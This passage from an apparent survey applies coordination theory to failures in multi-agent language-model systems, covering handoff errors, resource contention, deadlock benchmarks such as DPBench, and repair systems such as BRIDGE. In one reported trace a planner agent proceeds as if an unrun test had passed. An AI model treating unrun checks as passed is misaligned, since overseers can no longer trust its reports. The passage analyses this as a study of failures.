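Other recent work uses only part of the idea. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Malone and Crowston, but it relates failures to the pattern of communication between agents and takes its failure labels from MAST. *BRIDGE* (2026) traces handoff failures to broken dependencies in a provenance graph, which records where information came from. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) uses Thompson's three kinds of interdependence to classify benchmarks. Li and colleagues describe 28 failure patterns. Many of these would fit one of the five types, but Li and colleagues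 group them by areas such as task orchestration and shared state.

### Five types and three states

The table gives an example for each combination. Examples without a source are variations on the profit report. Li and colleagues also recorded coordination problems in runs that passed their tests, so each example shows a badly managed dependency but not necessarily a failed run.

| Type | Nobody recognized the dependency | Mechanism missing or unsuitable | Suitable mechanism carried out badly |
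|---|---|---|---|
| Producer–consumer | Mraz and colleagues: one agent deletes an attribute that another agent's debugging code still reads, and the plan does not mention this link | *Loop Engineering*: a server's reply that it accepted a request counts as proof that the new software is running | Liu and colleagues: a reviewer asks for checks on interrupted file transfers, and the tester tests an unrelated "square" function |
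| Shared resource | Li and colleagues: two agents each delete and recreate the same temporary path, and one continues with the wrong test data | Wang and colleagues: an access rule stops agents from overwriting each other's work, but only in the operations it covers | The plan gives the cost agent 30 calls because it can reuse the sales agent's region table, but it fetches the table again |
| Common output | *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*: agents unaware of each other make changes that conflict in behaviour | *Loop Engineering*: nothing marks an action as done, so a restarted run proposes the same code change twice | Khatua and colleagues: two agents agree on how their code will fit together, but the code applies the agreement differently |
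| Simultaneity | The sales agent and the cost agent read changing data an hour apart, and nobody considers the difference | The plan tells them to read the data together, but the software can only run one agent at a time | They agree to read the data at 18:00, and one starts late |
| Task–subtask | The plan leaves out "excluding returns", and nobody compares it with the request | Li and colleagues: a sub-agent reports that core parts of a package are missing, but no agent has the job of writing them | Li and colleagues: the main agent checks the combined program but ignores its error output, although it knows of differences there |

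### Hard cases

Some failures fit two rows. Barres and colleagues, who use Thompson's categories, label each task by its most demanding form of interdependence. This works because the categories are cumulative. Sequential interdependence includes pooled, and reciprocal includes both. The five types of dependency have no such order, so the choice between rows has to depend on what the activities needed.

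**An overwritten file** can be a shared resource or a common output, as Crowston conceded in the case of two engineers who edit one module. It is a common output if the finished file should contain both agents' work. The agents that recreated the same temporary path needed separate test data and happened to choose the same location, so theirs was a shared-resource failure, which separate paths would have prevented. Mraz and colleagues describe two agents that both changed a file of tests, where the final version needed both sets of changes. They note that putting the tasks in order would not be enough, because the system also needs a way to merge the results. Activities that only need to avoid overlapping in time stay under shared resources, as in Crowston's scheme.

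**A stale read**, in which an agent uses outdated information, can be a failure of precedence or of sharing. To tell which, the analyst can ask whether the result would have been acceptable if every agent had used the old version. For example, if a shop has moved from the northern to the southern region, and the sales agent uses the old region table while the cost agent uses the new one, the shop's revenue counts in the north and its costs in the south. This is a sharing failure, because the agents would have agreed if both had used the old table. But if the writer uses last month's costs because this month's haven't arrived, agreeing on the old figures would not help, so this is a precedence failure.

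The deleted attribute in the table is a usability failure, though it looks like a stale read. The agent that needed the attribute started after the other agent had finished, as planned, so the order was right, but the code it received was no longer usable.

**A mismatched interface** can be a usability failure or a common output that doesn't fit. In a case from Li and colleagues, one sub-agent wrote a function that returned file permissions as an integer, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". Neither had a complete description of the interface. The interface was their common output because both were still deciding what it should look like. If the function had already existed, the tests would have had to match it, and the mismatch would have been a usability failure.

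**Two problems can contribute to one failure.** The sales agent and the cost agent exceed the call limit partly because both fetch the region table. If only one did, they would need exactly 80 calls. The failure still belongs under shared resources because the call limit is the requirement they broke. It is useful to record the duplicate fetch as a contributing problem, since removing it is one way to fix the failure.

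**A requirement missing from the plan can later look like a bad handoff.** If the plan drops "excluding returns" but the writer still has the user's full request, the writer receives revenue figures that don't suit its task. From the handoff alone, this looks like a usability failure. Task–subtask is the better label, because the sales agent would have delivered the right figures if its assignment had been complete. The general rule is to label a failure by the earliest badly managed dependency that led to it and to record later ones as consequences. A missed chance to catch the error, such as the writer not questioning the figures, is also worth recording. If the sales agent had also delivered the figures in dollars, the wrong currency, the run would need both labels because the two failures would be independent.

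Asking questions in a fixed order helps to apply this rule consistently. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) uses this approach to sort failed runs by how far the agent got. If the agent took no action, the run gets the first label that matches: the agent never requested a necessary fact, requested the fact but did not obtain it, or obtained everything but did not deliver. According to the paper, these labels describe where a run stopped rather than why. To look for causes, an analyst can first compare the plan with the goal, then check the remaining dependencies in the order the activities took place.

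### How finely to divide the activities

The label also depends on how the analyst divides the work. In the table of activities above, calculating revenue is one activity, so a figure in dollars counts as a failed handoff to the writer. An analyst who lists currency conversion as a separate activity might find that no agent was assigned to it, which would make the same error a task–subtask failure. An analyst who treats the whole report as one activity would find no dependency.

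In Crowston's example, an outsider sees a purchasing department as performing one activity, "purchase materials", while its staff see a goal that requires many activities, such as finding suppliers and collecting bids. How resources are divided also matters. Two recipes may seem to need the same orange when one needs only the rind and the other only the pulp. Similarly, two agents that edit the same file may be working on unrelated functions.

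Ju reclassified ten business tasks under different but reasonable assumptions about timing, shared resources and reviews. For three of them, the new assumptions changed whether the task was classified as needing coordination. The sample is small and the labels describe the need for coordination rather than failures, but there is no obvious reason why failure labels would be more stable.

To diagnose a single system, an analyst can reasonably start by ending an activity wherever one agent passes something to another, and divide it further only if the error lies inside it. The resulting list of activities depends on how work is currently assigned. To compare a team with a solo baseline, or two teams of different sizes, the analyst needs a list based on the task itself, so that the same error gets the same label in each system. In both cases, analysts should settle the list before they assign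 labels and publish it with the labels. Otherwise, two people may seem to disagree about a failure when they have only divided the work differently.

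## Handoff errors: producer–consumer dependencies

Most handoff errors are failures of a producer–consumer dependency, which has three parts that require different repairs. If usability fails, the producer has to make something else; if transfer fails, the product has to be delivered to the consumer; and if precedence fails, the consumer has to wait for the product. The distinction is useful only if analysts can tell the parts apart in real traces and a system that manages one part can still fail on another.

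### Information that nobody passes on

The failed login mentioned earlier comes from a system that Cemri and colleagues built on AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday services such as e-mail, a music player and a contact list. Each service has its own agent, which has that service's documentation. A supervisor receives the user's task, has the user's passwords and contact details, and messages the service agents one at a time. In this run, the phone agent never gave the supervisor the required username format.

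This is a transfer failure because the phone agent never sent the supervisor a description of the username format. Without it, the supervisor supplied a username that the phone service could not accept. The bad username on its own looks like a usability failure, but the missing description came first and caused it.

The system's designers told the service agents to ask the supervisor whenever they needed clarification, but they describe no matching rule for the supervisor. The phone agent already knew the format and had no reason to ask about it. Arguably, then, both agents could have followed their instructions and still failed, which makes this way of sharing information unsuitable rather than badly carried out.

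Something similar happened in HyperAgent, where a planner relies on a "navigator" agent to search the code. In one trace, the agents were fixing a bug in Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The navigator found the function responsible, worked out the cause and drafted a corrected version in its own reasoning, but its message to the planner named only the file and the function. The planner then proposed to investigate how to change the error handling, which the navigator had just done. HyperAgent prescribes a format for the planner's requests, with one field for background and one for instructions, but here the information was lost in the navigator's reply.

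This is a weaker case than the login because the planner could have worked out the fix again, while the supervisor had no other obvious way to learn the format. In a similar trace, Cemri and colleagues note that proposing solutions was not the navigator's job. An analyst who calls every unshared thought a transfer failure will find one in nearly every trace, so it is better to keep the label for information that the consumer needed but did not have.

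### Information that the consumer cannot use

Another AppWorld task was to give five stars to every song in a user's Spotify playlists. The Spotify agent asked the supervisor for an access token, a credential that a service issues to a program. The supervisor looked up the user's stored passwords, and the system used a password as the token. This is a failure of usability alone, because the request reached the right agent and the answer came back in time but contained the wrong kind of credential.

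*AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of such errors. Annotators labelled every message between agents in 824 logs, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.84. The paper sorts the errors into four types based on research into human teamwork rather than coordination theory, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

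| Error | What goes wrong | Share of errors | Part of the dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | A message leaves out a condition, a unit or a special case | 29.1% | Transfer if the sender had the detail, otherwise usability |
| Referential drift | Agents use names or symbols that no longer refer to the same thing | 27.3% | Mostly usability |
| Signal corruption | A wrong value or malformed result passes as correct | 36.8% | Usability |
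| Capability gap | An agent receives work that its role is not equipped to do | 6.8% | None; this is a problem of task assignment |

A data gap can break either of two parts of the dependency. In one published example, an agent explains how to write a function that extends a text into the shortest possible palindrome, but it assumes the text is never empty, so the resulting function would crash on an empty one. The agent had not worked out what should happen in that case, so it was not withholding anything. This is a usability failure because the message itself was incomplete. The sender has to do more work to repair it, whereas the phone agent only had to send what it already knew.

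Referential drift is easier to classify. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an industrial analytics platform whose tools accepted any text as a station name. Agents could call the same station "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area". Each name makes sense by itself, but an agent that looks up one may not find data stored under another. A fixed list of names would prevent this. The platform also did not ensure that agents used the same version of the station list. Using different versions is a sharing failure by the earlier test for stale reads, because the agents would have agreed if both had used the old version.

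Signal corruption is the largest group, but also the least clearly a coordination failure. In one example problem, a reader finishes part of a book on Monday and a quarter of the remaining pages on Tuesday. An agent calculates a quarter of the whole book instead and passes on the wrong number. The label is formally right because the next agent receives something unusable. But an agent working alone could misread the question in the same way, and a solo baseline would show the failure too. Lin and colleagues concede that some errors come from flaws within single agents and that better communication will not remove them. They do not report how much of the 36.8% is of this kind.

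A capability gap arises, for instance, when an agent whose role is to explain things has to do algebra. This is an error in task assignment, which counts as a shared-resource problem.

None of the four types concerns precedence, because the annotators labelled messages. When an agent starts too early, the message it needs does not yet exist, so there is no faulty message to label. The shares therefore describe errors in messages and leave out this kind of failure between agents.

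### Asking at the handoff

Lin and colleagues also built a mechanism to guard against these errors. A small language model reads each message before it reaches the next agent, decides whether to ask about it, and if so chooses the agent to ask and writes the question. It learned this first from a stronger model's examples and then by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded questions that needed no follow-up and penalised the model for asking too often.

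They added this module to four existing multi-agent systems running on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, and tested them on five benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Average scores rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. With GPT-5 asking the questions instead, scores rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-5 made one of the systems 29% slower and 34% more expensive to run, while the small model made it 8% slower and 5% more expensive.

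By the module's own assessment, one question was enough to settle 82.5% of the data gaps it asked about, 75.4% of the corrupted signals, 58.3% of the cases of referential drift and 49.5% of the capability gaps. These figures don't measure whether the final answer was right. The order is what one would expect, since a sender can supply a missing detail in one reply but can't give an agent a skill it lacks.

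### When the data arrive and the answer is still wrong

A consumer can get the answer wrong even when the message contains everything it needs. This happens often in *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that divides the input of a computing problem equally among 2 to 100 agents. Each agent sees only its own part, but all of them must submit the answer for the whole. The 30 problems have three levels of difficulty, which depend on how much the agents have to exchange. To find the largest number in a list, each agent can report its own maximum to one collector. To compute running totals, agents mainly need results from their neighbours. To sort a list spread across all the agents, any agent may need data from any other.

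The agents chose sensible ways to communicate without being told how. When they had to find a maximum, they sent nearly all messages to one agent, which is close to the ideal pattern. They still failed most of the time. The best of three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded in 36.9% of runs, and the weakest succeeded in 8.2%.

The best means of transfer depended on the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best when each message went to all agents (40.4%) and worst when agents left files in a shared folder (31.5%). GPT-OSS-120B did best with messages to individual agents (20.3%) and worst with messages to everyone (14.4%). These results don't show that one channel is better in general, so developers should test the choice with the model they plan to use.

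The solo baseline shows that the problems themselves were not the main obstacle. With the data for two agents, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent that saw all the data solved 80% of the hardest problems, while two agents solved 41%. With the data for 50 agents, the single agent solved 26.7% and the team solved none. The single agent's decline shows that long inputs are also hard, but the team always did worse.

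Liu, Yang and colleagues conclude that agents gather the information and then fail to combine it. Part of their evidence is that, on the easiest problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a partial score of 88% but fully succeeded in only 62% of runs. On these problems, however, the partial score is the share of agents whose answer is close enough to the correct one, and a run succeeds only if every agent is right. A few agents that stopped early and never received all the data would produce the same gap.

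Their classification of about 300 runs is more informative. In 37.2% of the runs, at least one agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough of the others. In 29.9%, the agents submitted different answers, and in 28.6%, an agent had demonstrably received all the data but still computed the wrong result. The groups overlap, and 67 runs had both early submissions and conflicting answers.

In the blog post *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, Meiklejohn (2026) calls the result a reasoning problem that better coordination cannot make up for. This is convincing for the wrong computations. One agent received all the correct numbers it needed in time but submitted 619 instead of 620. The handoffs in that run worked, and it failed because the agent made a mistake.

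Some of the wrong computations in Silo-Bench may have been usability problems after all. The single agent in the solo baseline reads its data in one clean input, while an agent in a team collects the same data from many messages over several rounds, so the team's data may have been complete but hard to use in that form. Sun and colleagues controlled for something like this in their puzzle experiments by giving one agent both partial views, and that agent lost little performance. Silo-Bench has no such control, so it can't separate the two explanations.

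Meiklejohn's verdict does not fit the largest group, because an agent that submits too early may reason well about the data it has. In one run, an agent answered after contacting 28 of 100 agents and submitted 208 instead of 114. This is a precedence failure, because the agent consumed its inputs before the others had produced or sent them. It had no signal from the system that data were still missing. Liu, Yang and colleagues report that successful runs contained explicit synchronisation points, and they recommend building these into the protocol.

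### Reading too early

Mraz and colleagues studied precedence more directly by changing when agents were allowed to start. They gave teams four coding tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as planners and workers, and ran them under four arrangements:

- Sequential: one subtask runs at a time.
- Uncoordinated: as many subtasks as possible run at once, even where the plan puts one before another.
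- Task-ordered: subtasks run in parallel, but each waits for those that the plan puts before it.
- Conflict-ordered: in addition, two subtasks have to run in order if one changes data that the other reads or changes.

They counted two kinds of faulty reading separately. In a premature read, an agent uses another agent's output before that agent has finished. In the other kind, the earlier agent has finished, but its changes have broken something the later agent relies on, as with the deleted attribute described earlier. In coordination theory, the first is a failure of precedence and the second a failure of usability. Both became more frequent as the software ran more subtasks in parallel. Opus's plans had fewer subtasks than Haiku's, and fewer of these errors.

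How much the errors mattered depended on the task. The first task's description named the files to change and contained all the important dependencies. In that task, later agents repaired earlier faults on their own, and running without coordination cut time by a factor of up to 2.4 and cost by about 26%. In the second and third tasks, the planners knew too little about the bug and produced defective plans that no order of execution could fix.

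The fourth task shows the difference between precedence and usability most clearly. The agents had to remove an outdated argument from a component of Django, a framework for building websites. One agent changed the component, and three others updated the code that used it. The plan worked when it was run sequentially. The task-ordered arrangement was about 40% faster, but its result was faulty, even though each agent waited for the ones before it as planned. Waiting ensured that the component was finished, but not that the other agents could still use it.

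Mraz and colleagues then gave the failed plan back to the planner, which had to find the dependencies it had missed and write a new, conflict-ordered plan. The new plan succeeded with both models and ran 1.23 times faster than sequential execution, while using a similar number of tokens, the units of text that models process. This saved about 19% of the time, so making the results correct gave up roughly half of the time saving from parallel work.

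These results are averaged over five runs of only one task, and the planner had a failed run to learn from. A developer facing a new task would need such a run first. The footprints described earlier are meant to reveal such dependencies while the agents work, but Mraz and colleagues have not yet built an orchestrator that records them.

### Repairing handoffs selectively

*BRIDGE* describes a system of the same name that repairs handoffs during a run. It starts from a list of the facts that the task requires, with the agent that should supply each one. As the agents work, it adds their messages and tool results to a provenance graph, whose links record who produced a piece of information, who received it and who used it. From this graph it can detect three kinds of gap:

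- A required fact appears nowhere in the messages or tool results.
- A fact went to an agent other than the one that needs it.
- A fact reached the right agent, which did not use it.

The first two are transfer failures. The third does not clearly fit any of the three parts of the dependency. If there are several gaps, BRIDGE deals with the earliest one that other steps depend on, much like the earlier rule for labelling failures.

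It does not repair every gap it finds. A companion program, HandoffProbe, estimates beforehand whether a repair is likely to help. It damages a handoff on purpose and then continues the run twice from the same point, once with the repair and once without. Automatic tests determine whether each version solves the task. Over many such pairs, this gives the share of cases in which a repair helped, made no difference or did harm. BRIDGE combines these shares with the average cost *c* of the repair, on a scale where one typical repair costs 1:

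value = helped − 0.25 × no difference − 2 × harmed − 0.25 × *c*

BRIDGE attempts a repair only if its value is positive, it did harm in at most 5% of cases, and there were at least five cases. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, for example, writing available information into a message helped in 12 of 25 cases and never did harm. Its value is 0.48 − 0.25 × 0.52 − 0 − 0.25 = 0.10, so BRIDGE may use it. Asking the sender helped in only 8 of 52 cases, so its value is −0.31 and BRIDGE may not use it. After a repair, BRIDGE checks in the graph whether the gap has closed. If it hasn't, the original message goes through.

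On 90 problems from Silo-Bench, BRIDGE raised the success rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash from 63.3% to 75.6%. Sixteen runs that had failed without BRIDGE succeeded with it, while 5 that had succeeded without it failed. On TeamBench, a benchmark for teams with separate roles, the success rate rose from 48.9% to 60.0%. Both improvements are unlikely to be due to chance.

Much of this seems to come from BRIDGE repairing only some gaps. When the researchers let it repair every gap, success on Silo-Bench fell to 56.7%, below the rate without any repairs. Of the repairs it would normally have declined, 87.5% did not change the outcome, so agents evidently cope with most gaps. The researchers also tested their own version of AgentAsk, in which the main model decided when to ask. It helped slightly on TeamBench but lowered success on Silo-Bench with both models tested. The modest gains that Lin and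 colleagues measured may therefore depend on a clarifier trained to ask rarely, and on tasks that suit it.

The results for the second model, GPT-5.6-Terra, are harder to interpret. Success on Silo-Bench rose from 68.9% to 77.8%, but an appendix shows that BRIDGE used no tokens on rewriting messages in these runs because it skipped every token-intensive repair at the 429 handoffs it monitored. If the messages were unchanged, repairs can't explain the gain, and the paper offers no other explanation. The often-repeated figure of 2% extra tokens also comes from these runs and covers only the agents' own work. With monitoring included, total token use rose by 20.4%, and with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, where BRIDGE rewrote 41 messages, it rose by 50.5%.

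BRIDGE is less impressive at recognising handoff failures in existing traces. The test used 562 traces from the dataset of Cemri and colleagues, half of which contained a handoff failure. BRIDGE's F1 score, which combines the share of real failures found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 68.6% with one model and 69.8% with the other. A program that reported a handoff failure in every trace would score 66.7%, because it would find all the failures and be right half the time. The provenance graph therefore barely helped to tell handoff failures from other failures after a run.

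### A message that arrives and goes unused

The third kind of gap in BRIDGE, in which an agent doesn't use a message it has received, is a difficult case for coordination theory. Under the theory, the dependency is satisfied once a complete message reaches the right agent on time. In the restaurant, nobody needs to manage whether the customer eats the meal, but agents quite often leave messages unused.

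Some apparent handoff errors begin with an agent's own mistake. Cemri and colleagues give the example of a problem about a painter who needs seven hours per room and has painted 5 of 12 rooms. One agent computed 49 hours for the remaining seven rooms, then subtracted the 35 hours already worked and answered 14. It received another agent's solution with the correct answer of 49, reviewed it with a confidence of ten out of ten, and agreed that 49 was right, but then repeated its own answer of 14. The original mistake was in the agent's own arithmetic, and it would have made the same mistake alone. An analyst should record the ignored solution as a missed chance to correct that mistake.

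Another trace comes from a HyperAgent run on Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. An agent that was supposed to run a test told the planner that its output was "just an example". The planner thanked it for running the test and carried on as if the test had passed. This is a precedence failure, because the planner needed a test result and went ahead before one existed. Here, too, the planner ignored something it had been told, which is why nothing prevented the failure.

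The remaining cases are like the ignored announcements in CooperBench. If the same information would have helped in another form, the failure is one of usability. The message was hard to use, perhaps because it was buried in a long text. The tests in *BRIDGE* suggest that this is fairly common. Repeating the unused information in the message, next to the work it concerned, solved half of these cases, while asking the sender for it again tended to make things worse. The faults in these tests were artificial, so the proportion may be different in ordinary runs.

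In the other half, rewriting did not help, and calling the failure a handoff error is little use to a developer trying to fix it. The label should then record that the agents had a suitable mechanism but carried it out badly, and that the consumer ignored what it received. The developer then at least knows not to add another channel or a longer message. Mraz and colleagues would make the orchestrator responsible instead of the agents, since it can hold back a subtask until its inputs are ready, whether or not the agent has read the notification. This works for precedence, but an orchestrator cannot make an agent accept a correct solution that it has already read and agreed with.

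## Resource contention and actions that must be timed together

Coding agents have many shared-resource dependencies. They share files, their computer's memory and disk, and tools that only one agent can use at a time. They also share token budgets and are subject to shared rate limits, which cap the number of requests a model provider accepts per minute. Contention is competition between agents that try to use more of a resource than is available.

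Agents can compete for resources without working on the same task or even knowing of each other. *ToolSched* (2026), which proposes a scheduler for agents on one computer, points out that an agent in a container (an isolated software environment) is by default unaware of agents in other containers. If a command fails because the computer is overloaded, the agent may keep repeating it, which adds to the load. People who share a machine usually notice that it is busy and arrange to take turns.

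### Queues, priorities and budgets

Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *HiveMind*. In April 2026 they started 11 Claude Code agents at once to write scripts that demonstrate security flaws, all using the same account key for the model provider. Three failed with network errors after using about 45,000 tokens each, and the other eight finished. The researchers argue that the provider could have served all 11 in sequence, and that starting them five seconds apart would have prevented the three failures. This is plausible but inferred from a single incident.

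Their remedy is a program that sits between the agents and the provider and combines several classical mechanisms. A queue limits how many requests run at once. The limit rises by 0.5 when responses are fast enough and halves when they are slow or fail, so one error cuts it from 8 to 4, and two good measurements then raise it to 5. The queue runs urgent tasks first and, among equally urgent ones, those expected to need the fewest tokens. When an agent uses up its token budget, the program saves the agent's state and stops the agent.

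The program also resends failed requests, but it times them differently from the retries *ToolSched* warns against. The delay roughly doubles with each attempt, which gives the load time to fall, and it includes a random part so that agents whose requests failed together don't all retry at once.

In a test with a simulated provider, ten agents shared a limit of 50 requests per minute. All ten failed without the program, and one failed with it. These figures exaggerate the problem, because the simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from. In a simulated version of the April incident, 73% of unmanaged agents failed, compared with 27% in the real one. Agyemang and colleagues also found that resending requests mattered more than the queue. But in that test 13% of requests failed at random, whatever the load, which a queue can't prevent.

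Bug reports from everyday use show what happens when these mechanisms are missing. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) draws on more than 40,000 reports from six agent frameworks and describes several from one of them, OpenClaw. In one case, background tasks occupied every slot for running agents, and an urgent user message waited for over six hours. A priority order would have let it through. In another, helper agents kept their slots for more than 11 minutes after finishing their work. In a third, a fault made one agent call the provider repeatedly, and the resulting rate limit stopped all the other agents too. A separate budget for each agent would have kept the others running.

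The paper shows that these problems occur but gives no counts of them. It tested its scheduler only in simulation. Its summary reports that no stuck agents remained, but its results list seven under heavy load. The scheduler gradually raises the priority of tasks that have waited a long time, because a strict priority order can leave unimportant tasks waiting forever, a problem called starvation.

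Neither system uses bidding. Besides the extra coordination this requires, each agent would have to judge how much its own request is worth.

### How agents end up waiting for each other

Queues and budgets work well when each agent needs one resource at a time. Coordination is harder when an agent needs two resources together but gets them one after the other. The standard example is the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965.

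Five philosophers, A to E, sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A sits between forks 1 and 2, B between 2 and 3, and so on round to E, who sits between 5 and 1. To eat, a philosopher needs both adjacent forks and has to pick them up one at a time.

1. Everyone is hungry and picks up the fork on their left. A now has fork 1, B has 2, C has 3, D has 4 and E has 5.
2. Everyone reaches for the fork on their right, but a neighbour already has it.
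3. Nobody puts a fork down before eating, so they all wait forever.

This is a deadlock, a circle in which each member waits for something the next one holds. It happens even though no philosopher has done anything unreasonable and there are enough forks for two to eat at once.

Picking up forks in a fixed order prevents this deadlock. If everyone must pick up the lower-numbered of their two forks first, A, B, C and D begin as before, but E now needs fork 1 before fork 5. A has fork 1, so E waits without picking up fork 5. D takes it, eats, and puts down forks 4 and 5. C can then take fork 4 and eat, followed by B, A and finally E.

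The same rule works for any number of actors and resources. The actor holding the highest-numbered resource in use picks up resources in ascending order, so any others it still needs have higher numbers and are free. At least one actor can therefore always continue, and a circle of waiting cannot form.

The actors can follow the rule without exchanging messages, but they must know in advance what they will need. A philosopher who has fork 5 and then discovers they need fork 1 must put fork 5 down and start again. This is a limitation for agents, since nobody can fully predict which files an agent will open.

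### DPBench

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem. Each philosopher is a separate agent, and all the agents in a run use the same model. At each timestep, an agent learns the state of its two forks and chooses to grab the left one, grab the right one, release what it has, or wait. An agent with both forks eats automatically and puts them down. A run lasts at most 30 timesteps. The agents either all choose at once or take turns. When they take turns, each can see what the others have done.

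The table shows the results for five agents that could not send messages. All five models have since been replaced by newer ones.

| Player | Runs per condition | Deadlock, all at once | Deadlock, taking turns | Meals per timestep, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% | 0% | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% | 60.0% | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% | 25.0% | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 0% | 0.271 |
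| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% | 0% | 0.146 |
| Random actions | 30 | 13.3% | 0% | 0.303 |

When all the agents acted at once, every model deadlocked more often than random play. This is probably because copies of one model with the same instructions tend to make the same choice at the same moment, which leads to deadlock when all five do it, whereas random players rarely all choose the same thing. For GPT-5.2, the difference may be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for its deadlock rate (11% to 47%) overlaps that of random play (5% to 30%).

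The deadlock rate understates how well the models performed. GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok all managed nearly 50% more meals than random play. The rate may be misleading partly because the benchmark counts a deadlock as soon as the philosophers hold all the forks and nobody has two. A true deadlock is permanent, but here an agent could still release its fork at the next step.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most often. The agents again acted all at once.

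| Change | Runs | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90.0% |
| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7% |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5.0% |
| A rule for which fork to take first | 20 | 0% |
| Advice to wait a turn or two now and then | 20 | 0% |
| Advice to predict what the neighbours will do | 20 | 5.0% |
| No stated goal | 20 | 100% |
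| Memory of the last five timesteps | 20 | 90.0% |
| Ten philosophers and ten forks | 30 | 10.0% |

The standard instructions already explained what a deadlock was and made avoiding it a goal. The agents therefore knew about the dependency but lacked a mechanism for managing it.

A single round of messages coordinates agents poorly because they all write at the same time. All five can announce that they will take the left fork, and none can respond before acting. With three rounds, they can see the clash and change their plans. Their actions matched their announcements only 76% of the time, but that was enough to avoid deadlock. The extra rounds required four to five times as many calls to the model.

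Under the rule for the first fork, even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. The paper calls this "resource ordering", but it differs from the numbered forks described above. It prevents deadlock too, because a deadlock requires everyone to hold a left fork or everyone to hold a right fork. The rule added no overhead and led to more meals than three rounds of messages (0.733 per timestep against 0.557), though it distributed them less evenly. All 20 runs with the rule produced the same number of meals, so the agents evidently followed it exactly, and the 20 runs provide little more information than one.

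The advice to predict the neighbours' actions is a limited test of reasoning, because it also included a suggestion to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once.

The paper concludes that the protocol (the rules for acting and communicating) decides the outcome, and that the model's capability does not. The claim about the protocol is well supported for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although zero deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. The claim about capability goes too far, because deadlock rates under the same protocol ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the model, and nobody tested the extra rounds or the ordering rule on the other four models.

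The results for taking turns are the weakest part of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 12 of 20 runs and Grok 4.1 in 5. These runs failed because they reached the time limit, which the benchmark also counts as a deadlock, not because of circular waiting. In its failed runs, Claude chose to wait in about 36% of its actions, while Gemini did so in about 11%. An ordering rule might not help, because agents that keep waiting can stall even when they have a safe move.

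How the benchmark counts timeouts is also unclear. According to the paper, a run that reaches the time limit is a deadlock unless every philosopher has eaten a target number of meals. But random players who took turns averaged 1.4 meals per run, too few for five philosophers to have one each, and none of their runs counted as deadlocks. The researchers cannot have applied the rule as written, so the 60% and 25% figures deserve little weight.

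### Locks in deployed coding agents

Contention between real coding agents looks more ordinary. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had hundreds of agents build a web browser. In its first design, agents of equal rank claimed tasks in a shared file, and a lock was supposed to let only one agent change the file at a time. Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, tried to take a lock they already had, or changed the file without one. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three. Lin adds in a later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, that more detailed instructions did not help, and that the agents rarely used a tool that let them wait for another agent to finish.

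The agents used locking badly, but it was also unsuitable. Lin notes that even when it worked correctly, it was a bottleneck because every agent needed the same file.

Engineers at Anthropic describe a lock that relies less on the agents. Each agent claims a task by writing a small file named after the task. If two agents claim the same task, the version control software Git forces the second to choose another, so agents cannot ignore the lock by mistake. Each lock covers a single task, so an agent that is slow to release one delays only that task.

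Cursor instead first let agents read the shared file freely and rejected a change only if the file had been altered since the agent read it. This was more robust, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks, which Lin blames on the lack of hierarchy. In the final design, planning agents hand out tasks, and each worker has its own copy of the code. This removes most of the competition for files, though the workers still have to merge their changes.

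The agents still shared one computer. When hundreds of them compiled the browser at once, they read and wrote many gigabytes per second, and the disk slowed them all down. Dividing the program into smaller packages greatly reduced the time they spent waiting. An agent's time can also be scarce. Cursor had assigned one agent to check and merge all changes, but removed it when hundreds of workers were queuing for its approval.

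These posts are Cursor's account of its own product. They include no controlled comparisons, and Cursor changed models as well as designs during the work. Still, the agents were working on a real program, and forgotten locks and long waits are easy to recognise in a log. Neither post describes agents waiting on each other in a circle, as in DPBench, and Lin mentions deadlocks only as a bug in code the agents wrote. There is therefore good evidence of overload, blocked slots and misused locks in deployed systems, but the evidence for deadlock between agents comes from the puzzle in DPBench.

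### Telling contention from simultaneity

A simple test for contention is whether the problem would go away if there were enough copies of the resource for everyone. The dining philosophers would not have to wait if each had two forks, and coding agents would not compete for a disk if each had its own machine.

Adding copies of a resource does not remove the need for agents to act at the same time. If a log is too heavy for one person, two people have to lift it together, and adding a second log just as heavy doesn't let either of them lift one alone.

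A second copy would not help with Malone and Crowston's example of two deposits to one bank balance either, because each copy would contain only one deposit and the account should contain both. By the earlier rule for overwritten files, the balance is a common output, and a lock is one way to manage it. Other activities that must not overlap, such as two speed tests on one computer, belong under contention because a second computer would resolve the conflict. The simultaneity constraint then covers only activities that must happen together.

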